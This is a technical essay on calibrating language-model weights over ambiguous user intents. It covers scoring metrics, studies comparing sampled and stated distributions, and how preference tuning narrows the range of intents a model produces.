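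If a user means C, the perfect weights for that user would be 1 for C and 0 for everything else, but no assistant can be expected to know this from the request alone. The correct weights give C 0.20, and the overconfident model from the earlier examples gives it 0.05. One user who means C can't prove either set wrong. That answer is four times as probable under the correct weights, which is slight evidence for them, but the next user may mean A, which is 1.7 times as probable under the model's weights. Of 100 users who send the same request, about 20 will mean C and the model's weights predict only five, which makes it fairly clear that the model's weights are wrong.

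Few requests arrive 100 times in the same words, so most tests of calibration pool different requests. There are several ways to do this.

*Confidence calibration* looks only at the intent with the highest weight. Among all requests where that weight is $c$, the top intent should be the true one in a proportion $c$ of cases:

$$P(\text{top intent is true} \mid \text{top weight} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

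*Distribution calibration* applies the same test to the whole list of weights $q = (q_1, q_2, \ldots)$:

$$P(\text{intent } i \text{ is true} \mid \text{weights} = q) = q_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } q$$

Weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05 for A to D would pass the first test on the customer file, since 35% of users mean A. They would fail the second, because they give D a quarter of the weight it should have.

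*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains both definitions for classifiers with fixed categories, such as cat, dog and toad. Intents have no fixed categories because the possible meanings differ between requests. For example, "book something for Friday" cannot mean "remove duplicate rows". The natural substitute is to pool intents by rank, from highest weight to lowest. Among all requests with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, the first intent should be what the user meant 35% of the time, the second 25%, and each of the other two 20%.

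Pooling requests lets errors on one cancel errors on another. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter standard for tasks where people disagree: the model's probabilities should match the distribution of human judgements on each input separately. For an assistant, this would mean that the weight on each intent matches the share of the request's senders who have that intent. This standard is the most useful for choosing which questions to ask, but the hardest to test, because it requires many people per request.

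### Scoring the weights

The overconfident model assigns weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10 to intents A, B, C and D, while the actual shares of users with those intents are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Different measures capture different parts of this error.

The log score is the logarithm of the weight on the true intent. With the sign reversed it is the log loss, for which lower is better:

$$\text{log loss} = -\log_2 q_{\text{true}}$$

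The model's loss is 0.74 bits for a user who means A, and 2.00, 4.32 and 3.32 bits for users who mean B, C and D. Weighted by the share of users who mean each one, the average loss is 2.29 bits. Perfect weights would still give an average loss of 1.96 bits, the entropy of those shares.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the weights and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true intent and 0 for the others:

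$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

For a user who means A, the model scores $(0.60-1)^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.235$. The average over all users is 0.830, and perfect weights would average 0.735.

Log loss and the Brier score need only one true intent per user. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best possible score on average. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model with the log score for this reason. It also explains that stricter forms of calibration are worth having because someone with calibrated probabilities can correctly estimate a decision rule's average loss in advance, while weaker forms give weaker guarantees. An assistant that uses the model's weights and always removes duplicates would estimate its accuracy at 60%, but its actual accuracy would be only 35%.

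The expected calibration error (ECE) measures confidence calibration. It groups requests into bins $B_m$ by their top weight, compares the average top weight in each bin (conf) with the fraction of top intents that were true (acc), and averages the gaps over all $n$ requests:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If every request is the customer-file one, there is a single bin and the ECE is $|0.35 - 0.60| = 0.25$. Suppose there is also a second, equally common request whose top intent has a weight of 0.60, but 85% of senders mean it. The bin's accuracy is then 0.60 and the ECE is zero, although the model's weight is off by 0.25 for each request. The ECE can also depend on how many bins the researcher chooses.

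If the users' shares $\pi_i$ are known, one can compare the two distributions directly. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\pi_i - q_i|$$

For the customer file, the total variation distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the weight would have to move from intent A to C and D. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i \pi_i \log_2(\pi_i/q_i)$, is 0.33 bits, which equals the amount by which the model's average log loss exceeds that of perfect weights.

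All of these scores depend on what counts as the true intent. A test of intent weights has to use what each user meant, including the less common meanings, because scoring every request against its most common meaning penalizes correct weights. Baan's group demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an artificial classifier that reproduced the human votes exactly. Its top answer always matched the majority label, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was much lower because people disagreed. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. On the customer file, perfect weights scored against the label "A" would have an accuracy of 1 and a top weight of 0.35, for an ECE of 0.65.

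### A true intent with no weight

If a user means C and C is not on the list, its weight is zero and the log loss is $-\log_2 0$, which is infinite. A single such user makes the average infinite, however good the weights are for everybody else. An ordinary classifier rarely has this problem because it gives every category at least a tiny probability, but a short list of sampled intents has it whenever coverage fails.

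Total variation stays finite but can't fall below the missing mass. If 20% of users mean something that is not on the list, those intents get zero weight, so at least 0.20 of the weight is in the wrong place. Weighting the listed intents in their correct proportions achieves this minimum.

Reserving some weight for unlisted intents is one way to keep the log loss finite, but the average then depends heavily on the amount reserved. With C missing, each user who means C adds a loss of 6.6 bits if the reserve is 0.01, and 10 bits if it is 0.001. Leaving these users out of the average is worse, because omitting intents can then lower the loss. The perfectly proportioned list of A, B and D has an average log loss of 1.55 bits among the users it covers, lower than the 1.96 bits of the perfect complete list. It seems best to report coverage alongside any such average.

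### Three hard cases

The table compares four sets of weights for the customer file. The third set gives all four intents equal weight, and the fourth omits C but keeps A, B and D in the right proportions. The ECE values are for this request alone.

| Weights on A / B / C / D | Log loss (bits) | Brier | ECE | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.20 / 0.20 (correct) | 1.96 | 0.735 | 0 | 0 |
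| 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.05 / 0.10 (the model) | 2.29 | 0.830 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.750 | 0 if ties are broken at random | 0.10 |
| 0.44 / 0.31 / 0 / 0.25 | infinite | 0.789 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Equal weights do better than the model's on every measure here because the users' shares are fairly even. If 94% of users meant A and 2% meant each of the other three intents, equal weights would still have a log loss of 2 bits, against 0.42 for the correct weights, and a total variation of 0.69. Their ECE would remain zero, because with four equal weights and a random tie-break, the assistant is 25% confident in its top intent and right 25% of the time, whatever users want. A complete list with equal weights therefore always passes the confidence calibration test, even when users strongly prefer one intent. Pavlovic describes a similar case, in which a model labels every picture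 "cat" with 70% confidence because 70% of the pictures show cats.

The list without C scores better than the model's complete list on the Brier score, ECE and total variation, but its log loss is infinite. Which result is more useful depends on whether the assistant can ask more questions, because a later answer can raise a weight of 0.05 but not a weight of zero.

Privacy officers are the third case. Weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 are perfectly calibrated across all senders, but for the officers their total variation is 0.50. Using the job title would reduce log loss by about one bit per officer, but would reduce the average across all senders by only 0.12 bits, because officers are a tenth of the senders and the weights were nearly right for the rest. The original weights are the best available if the assistant couldn't see the job title, but a mistake if it could, because they ignore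 information that would have changed the result for most officers.

Data from people can also hide such groups. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compare models with the answers of about 40 people per item and treat all the answers as draws from one distribution. They note that they can't easily verify this assumption because they don't know whether the participants had similar backgrounds.

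### Confidence in facts is a different quantity

Most research on calibration in language models concerns factual answers. If a model assigns a 70% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia, the missing 30% reflects gaps in its knowledge, and a better-informed model would assign 100%. The weight of 0.35 on "remove duplicate rows" instead reflects differences between users. A model with perfect knowledge of all its users would still assign 0.35 if given only those five words. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Band and colleagues trained a model to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", and its calibration carried over to scientific questions and biographies. Those are all matters of fact, so we can infer little from the result about how well the model would weight intents.

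*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that common measures of uncertainty don't separate the two, even in combination. In one of its examples, a predictor that treats varied outputs as a sign of error estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer to an ambiguous question.

Nahum and colleagues attribute part of the problem to judging ambiguity by how much a model's answers vary. Two readings of "the tallest building in the world", by highest occupied floor or by the tip, may lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. A clear question can also look ambiguous if different wordings of the same reading lead to different answers. They instead had a model list clarified versions of each question, merged those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the result. On three benchmarks, they measured how often an ambiguous question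 scored higher than a clear one, where 50% is chance. Their method averaged 63.3%, and the best answer-based method averaged 60.9%.

They also tried weighting the readings, either by how often each appeared in the generated list or by likelihoods the model estimated in a separate step. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the two methods did almost equally well, but this doesn't mean that either gave accurate weights. Entropy stays the same if two readings swap weights, so a method that gave privacy officers' weights to everyone else and vice versa could still do well at detecting ambiguity.

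### Comparisons with human readings

None of the studies below compares the weights a model gives to the possible intents behind a request with how often people who send that request have each intent. The closest evidence is about the different readings of ambiguous sentences.

Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, had models translate sentences such as "The boy saw the man with the telescope" into logical formulas. Each sentence has two readings, and each reading has a different formula. They also showed 80 sentences, covering four kinds of ambiguity, to three annotators each and asked which reading they preferred and how confident they were. All three annotators agreed on 42 of the 80 sentences.

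The study compared people with Codegen-16B, an open model trained on code and text. The model generally favoured the same reading as the annotators on three of the four kinds of ambiguity, but not on sentences like the one about the telescope. It also mostly gave every sentence of a kind the same extreme probability, whereas people's preferences changed with the words in the sentence. In the customer-file example, this would be like knowing that "clean up" usually means removing duplicates without noticing what kind of file it is. Three annotators per sentence give only a rough idea of the human distribution, but this is unlikely to explain why the model was nearly certain about sentences that divided them.

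A second experiment was more encouraging. The prompt contained ten worked examples of the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers varied how many used each reading. The models' probabilities followed those proportions fairly well. For Codegen-16B, the mean squared error was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the kind of ambiguity, or typical errors of about 17 to 32 percentage points. If this carries over to requests, a company that had recorded what earlier users wanted could improve the weights by showing the model those cases.

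More recent work has also mostly tested old models. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) tested seven models with at most seven billion parameters on English and Chinese sentences. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree or other, or that they all climbed the same one. People prefer the first reading, and six of the seven models significantly favoured it in English. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which a single child climbed them all. In English, four of the models significantly favoured the other reading, and three showed no clear preference. The study measured how much weight a model gave each reading by how predictable the sentence was after a short story that fitted that reading, so the wording of the stories may have affected the results.

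Both studies concern what a sentence means, which is a narrower question than what its sender wants. For example, "Clean up the customer file" has hardly any grammatical ambiguity, but the four intents behind it differ in what the person plans to do with the file.

### Comparisons over words and choices

Ilia and Aziz have more human data per item, but on an easier task. About 40 people each supplied the next word for 2,687 beginnings of English passages. The average total variation between their answers and words sampled from a model was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time, tested on a random 500 of the beginnings. Two halves of the human answers to the same beginning differed by 0.42, and the researchers had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to match that figure. Much of the distance between a model and a small group of people therefore comes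 from the size of the group, and a comparison of intent weights would need a similar baseline. ECE was again misleading, since GPT-2 scored as better calibrated than the people when both were judged against the word in the original passage.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, study whole distributions over choices. They gave nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families a traveller's age, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability of each of 300 American airports being the destination. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times. The models stated these probabilities directly, and sampling one destination at a time might give different distributions.

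A given model's five most probable destinations soon settled, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones. But different models gave very different answers. Huang and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical. Between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. The 70 and 405 billion versions named the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller profiles. Changing the traveller's age within one model shifted the distribution by 0.33 on average, about as much as switching between the two larger models. In the single setting with figures for Qwen and Mistral, models of different sizes within each family were 0.14 to 0.28 apart. The Llama models were 0.17 to 0.33 apart in that setting, so the families may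 not differ much in how their answers vary with model size.

The group checked its results with 300 restaurants and 300 household products. According to the main text, it again found that a model's top choices settle quickly. The comparisons between models cover airports.

The study shows that the models can't all be close to real travellers' preferences, though it can't identify which is closest because it included no human travellers. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so if two models' distributions have a divergence of 0.50 from each other, at least one must have a divergence of 0.125 or more from the true distribution, whatever that is. The same reasoning would apply to intents, and it provides a simple test for an assistant without records of its users. If two models weight the readings of a request very differently, at least one set of weights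 is wrong, though agreement wouldn't show that either is right.

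## Why sampled frequencies and stated probabilities disagree

A model's "distribution over intents" can mean the probability it assigns to each intent's text, how often it produces each intent across separate conversations, or the percentage it writes next to each intent. These three measures can give the same intent very different weights, even for the same request.

### One intent, many wordings

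A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments, so longer texts usually get lower probabilities. Suppose the model writes "Remove duplicates" as two fragments with a probability of 0.5 each, and "Delete customers who have not ordered in two years" as ten fragments with a probability of 0.7 each. The two texts then have probabilities of 0.25 and about 0.03, mostly because one is longer. Averaging the fragment probabilities instead favours the longer text by 0.7 to 0.5, but this difference also has little to do with what users want.

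Looking only at the first fragment's probability removes the effect of length but can't distinguish answers that begin with the same fragment. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) give the example of "move left" and "move right" in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. "Remove duplicate rows" and "remove personal details" would have the same problem. Also, if a model reasons at length before it answers, the probabilities when it writes the answer may only reflect a choice it has already made.

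Counting replies over many conversations avoids these problems, provided that the assistant groups the replies by meaning. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the formal version:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gives the reply $y$, and $\varphi(y)$ is the outcome that the reply expresses. The probability of an intent is therefore the sum of $P(y)$ over every reply that expresses it, so the probability of any single wording is only a lower bound.

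Suppose 100 conversations about the customer file return "fix spelling and formatting" 25 times in exactly those words. They return the removal of duplicates 60 times, but in four wordings that appear 20, 16, 14 and 10 times. The remaining 15 return personal details ten times and inactive customers five times, each in a single wording. An assistant that counts wordings would rank formatting first, even though removing duplicates is the most common intent. It would also overestimate the uncertainty, because the entropy is 2.66 bits over wordings but 1.49 bits over intents. The 1.17-bit difference comes from word choice, and asking the user a question could not usefully reduce it.

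Grouping too broadly has the opposite effect. "Remove old entries" could refer to duplicates from an earlier import or to customers who stopped buying, and merging these would hide a difference that the assistant needs to ask about. A sensible rule is to merge two descriptions only if the same finished file would satisfy both. Arabi's group mostly avoided this problem because its tasks had short answers, such as "Heads" or a number, which a simple program could match to an outcome.

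### Repeated calls return the favourite

Even with perfect grouping, frequencies can be misleading, because a model that has to give one answer tends to give the one it assigns the highest probability. This is sensible for a single guess about a user. For the customer file, always guessing A is right 35% of the time, while picking intents at random in the correct proportions is right only 26.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20²). So a model might return A in all 100 conversations because A is the best single guess.

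Explicitly asking for a random draw doesn't solve the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) put a target distribution in the prompt and asked GPT-4o for one draw from it in each of 200 separate calls.

| Target in the prompt | Share of calls that returned GPT-4o's favourite |
| --- | --- |
| 70% / 30% | 100% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 98% |
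| 40% / 30% / 15% / 10% / 5% | 100% |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% |
| 1 to 5, all equally often | 94% |

When the researchers swapped the percentages in the 70/30 target, GPT-4o switched from always returning A to always returning B, so the percentages affected only which option it favoured. When asked only for "a random integer from 1 to 100", GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

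Models differ in how strongly they concentrate on one answer. In the same test with integers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its replies. GPT-5.4 came within a total variation distance of 0.13 of a 70/30 target, but its distance from one of the five-way targets was 0.50. Across five models from different companies and five targets, the distance exceeded 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations.

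The order of the options can also determine which one is favoured. Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the replies favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the replies favoured "left" and "right". If an assistant has the model pick from a list of intents, how often each intent is picked could therefore reflect its position on the list rather than its probability.

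### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the weights

Before a model picks a fragment, it computes a score called a logit for each option. If the logits of two options differ by $\Delta$, sampling at temperature $T$ makes the higher one $e^{\Delta/T}$ times as likely as the other. For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats, the unit for logits with natural logarithms. At a temperature of 1, that makes the favourite about 2.5 million times as likely as the alternative, when the ratio should be 7 to 3. The temperature that would produce the right ratio is

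$$T = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

GPT-4o users can set the temperature no higher than 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,600 to one. The gap was only 6.5 nats when the prompt didn't include the target percentages, so stating them made the output more lopsided.

The gap exceeded 14 nats on only some of the targets. It was 3.75 nats for the three-way target, but the first two options would still need a temperature of about 7 to match that target. No finite temperature can produce 1 and 5 equally often, because options with different logits never become exactly equally likely. A very high temperature would also make the model sample numbers that the target excludes.

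Changing the temperature also cannot correct a model that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. Arabi's group told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to simulate a coin that lands on heads with a probability of 0.005, and the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. "Heads" would remain more likely than "Tails" at any temperature above zero. On 100 other targets, the researchers used their knowledge of each target to find the best temperature for it, but this removed only 19% of the error.

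Temperature can work better when a model ranks the options roughly correctly and only exaggerates the differences between them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models' probabilities for survey answers with how people had answered. Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature cut the average total variation distance from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B.

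### Base models are better samplers, but not good ones

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, sample more accurately than the chat models made from them. Jang's group compared the two on five target distributions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
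| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can't be the only cause, since the Mistral model's developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning on example responses. For OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code and other ordinary text had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's.

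The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none, which weakens the comparison between them. But the researchers also ran a test in which they kept the prompt the same and added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model a quarter at a time. Qwen2.5's error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, so the prompts explain only part of the difference between base and chat models.

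An assistant could use a base model to sample intents, but the base models in the table failed on both five-way targets, with errors of 0.30 to 0.37. They also don't reliably follow instructions, which is why they needed the examples.

### Describing a distribution works better than sampling from it

When Jang's group asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities, or to list 20 draws in a single reply, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The lists were not random samples, since the items came in almost the same order across ten replies to the same prompt. The model had apparently arranged each list to have the right proportions. When the researchers asked for a list of only one item, the old error returned.

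This result is weak evidence of how well models can estimate distributions, because the prompt already contained the target and GPT-4o only had to repeat it. Surveys are a better test. Meister and colleagues had five models predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer questions about politics, values and books. For GPT-4, the average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.229 when it wrote percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a string of 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its next-token probabilities. Those probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer equal weight, which scored 0.363. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written distributions for this reason.

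Jang's group tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with the public's answers. They simulated the survey in a common way, by describing a person to the model, recording its answer, and repeating this for many people. They used 100 descriptions, each with six traits such as age and party. For a sample of these people and questions, they gave the model the same description and question 50 times, and in 57% of cases its answer never changed.

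| Method | Average total variation from the survey |
| --- | --- |
| One answer from each simulated person | 0.46 |
| The same, with a varied prompt | 0.36 |
| One written distribution for the whole population | 0.22 |

The methods differ in more than sampling, since the simulated people answer as individuals and the written distribution covers the whole population. But the choice of simulated people doesn't seem to explain the gap, because matching them to each survey's actual respondents gave an error of 0.48, about the same as before.

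The varied prompt changed the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The study also tested rephrasing on five open-ended questions, such as what the country's most important problem is. These are closer to intents because the model has to produce the answers itself. On four smaller models, rephrasing raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats, or 1.4 bits. The study doesn't compare these answers with people's, so the added variety didn't necessarily make them more accurate. An assistant that tries this should rephrase its own instructions and leave the user's words alone, because "tidy the client list" may suggest different intents from "clean up the customer file".

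Written probabilities have their own sources of error. A model that writes multiples of 5% has to give an intent with a 2% share either 0% or at least 5%. It also writes each number after the previous ones, so if the first three of four add up to 95%, the last gets 5% regardless of how many users have that intent. Some written probabilities are unrelated to the actual distribution. When Arabi's group had the small Qwen model list outcomes with probabilities, using the prompt from the *Verbalized Sampling* paper, the lists for 46 of 100 targets contained only zeros. The best version of the prompt produced more usable lists, but their median total variation distance from the target was 0.71. The same model had correctly named the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of targets in five of six families, so identifying a distribution was evidently not enough for it to write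 down the probabilities accurately.

### Training a model to sample the distribution in its prompt

*Sample What You Say* tries to fix the sampling itself. The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt many times, here 64. GRPO scores every reply, subtracts the group's average score, and makes replies with above-average scores more likely. A score for how well the whole group matches the target would be the same for all 64 replies, so subtracting the average would leave nothing to learn from. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each reply its own score:

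$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the outcome in reply $i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the other 63 replies with the same outcome. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model returns A 60 times and B four times. Each A scores 2 × (0.70 − 59/63) = −0.47, and each B scores 2 × (0.30 − 3/63) = 0.50. Subtracting the average of −0.41 gives −0.06 for A and 0.92 for B, so training makes B much more likely. The expected update reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target, $\sum_x (\pi(x) - q(x))^2$, apart from a small bias from the subtraction.

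The group trained the small Qwen model separately on mathematical distributions and on a mix of survey answers and draws from urns of coloured balls. The table gives the median excess error, which is the total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The first two rows leave out one family of distributions with many rare outcomes.

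| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical distributions used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| Five new families | 0.589 | 0.376 |
| New survey questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences, not used in training | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Urns and surveys, without probabilities in the prompt | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Training generalized well to new questions of a familiar kind but less well to new families of distributions. The probability of "Heads" for the biased coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times the target. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed after the mathematical training but dropped by 2.1 points after the survey training.

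The last row of the table is the most relevant to intents, because the model had to work out the distribution itself. But it combines two different tasks. For an urn, the prompt describes the balls, so the model can calculate the answer. For a survey question, the prompt gives the respondent's country, and the model needs information about opinion there that the prompt doesn't supply. The combined figure doesn't show how much training helped with survey questions.

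Another test required the model to construct the possible answers. The prompt named a parent and eight children and asked for a random pair of siblings. After training, the share of the 28 possible pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws rose from 71% to 93%. This suggests that training can improve coverage as well as the weights on answers, although the names in the prompt determined which pairs were valid.

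### Whether the stated weights are right for intents

Despite its title, *Sample What You Say* trains a model to match percentages that the researchers put in the prompt, not the model's own estimates. An assistant's developers could try using the model's own estimates of user intent as targets, but the trained model would then reproduce any mistakes in them. Training would also push the probability of any intent missing from the estimates towards zero, because its target would be zero.

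The survey results are better evidence that models have learned something about people, since GPT-4o had no percentages to copy. But an error of 0.22 is nearly as large as the 0.25 gap between the overconfident model's weights for the customer file and the users' actual shares. Models can also write or simulate stereotypes. In the study by Meister and colleagues, models answering as Democrats gave "very likely" as their answer about reading a given book 25% of the time, while the real figure was 12%. American survey results are widely published, so the models may have learned some of them in training. There is much less public information about what office workers mean by "clean up". Jang and colleagues acknowledge that written distributions may be less accurate for groups that the training data doesn't cover, and that nobody can check this in advance without data from those groups.

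Surveys also come with a fixed set of answers, so the model only has to weight them. With "Clean up the customer file", it has to generate the possible intents too. Suppose it lists A at 45%, B at 30% and D at 25%, which add up to 100% and are close to the correct proportions for those three intents. If an ordinary random number generator drew from this list many times, the frequencies would match the stated weights almost perfectly, but it would never draw C because the model left C off the list.

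Sampled and stated weights can agree and both be wrong, as two models can, but a difference between them can reveal a hypothesis missing from the written list. If the model returns C in 5% of separate conversations, C has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 of them. The assistant could then add C to the list, though 5% would still be too low a weight.

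## Why preference tuning narrows the list of intents

Preference tuning trains a model on people's judgements of which responses are better, and it tends to reduce the variety of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to raters slightly favouring text that sounds familiar. Training can magnify that preference until common answers crowd out the others. If the same thing happens to intents, an assistant that samples them will mostly produce the obvious readings of a request.

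### From a preference for typical text to a narrower distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

They then train the language model, $\pi$, to earn a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it was before this stage. For a single request, the training maximizes

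$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Now define a distribution $\pi^*$ by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

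The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model, but it fits a model of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

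Zhang's group adds an assumption about the reward. It splits the reward into the response's true usefulness and a bonus for typical text, using the reference model's log-probability to measure how typical a text is:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

(The full version has a noise term that is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels.) Because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the optimum becomes

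$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. Their probabilities are then proportional to the reference probabilities raised to a power greater than one, so the more likely responses become even more likely relative to the others.

Suppose the reference model's probabilities for the four intents behind "Clean up the customer file" match the share of users who have each intent. Suppose also that all four intents are equally good answers and that the model has one wording for each. The powers below are invented.

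| Power, $1+\alpha/\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Chance that five samples contain only A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no bias) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 46% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

With a power of 4, a list made from five samples covers 63% of users on average, down from 77% with no bias. Rare intents fare much worse, and one with a reference probability of 0.01 would drop to about one in two million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. That is true, but an assistant that takes a few dozen samples would almost never find an intent that rare.

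Because the power applies to whole texts rather than to intents, sharpening can even reverse the order of two intents. Suppose the reference model divides A's 0.35 evenly among seven wordings but has only one wording for B. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.05, far below B's 0.25. After sharpening with a power of 4, B has almost 99% of their combined weight, although A is more common among users.

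### How well the evidence supports the premises

The direct evidence for the bonus comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the response that a base model found more probable also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

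The group also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and a correct answer may be both more probable and more likely to be preferred. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

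Two responses with the same HelpSteer correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the estimated bonus could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

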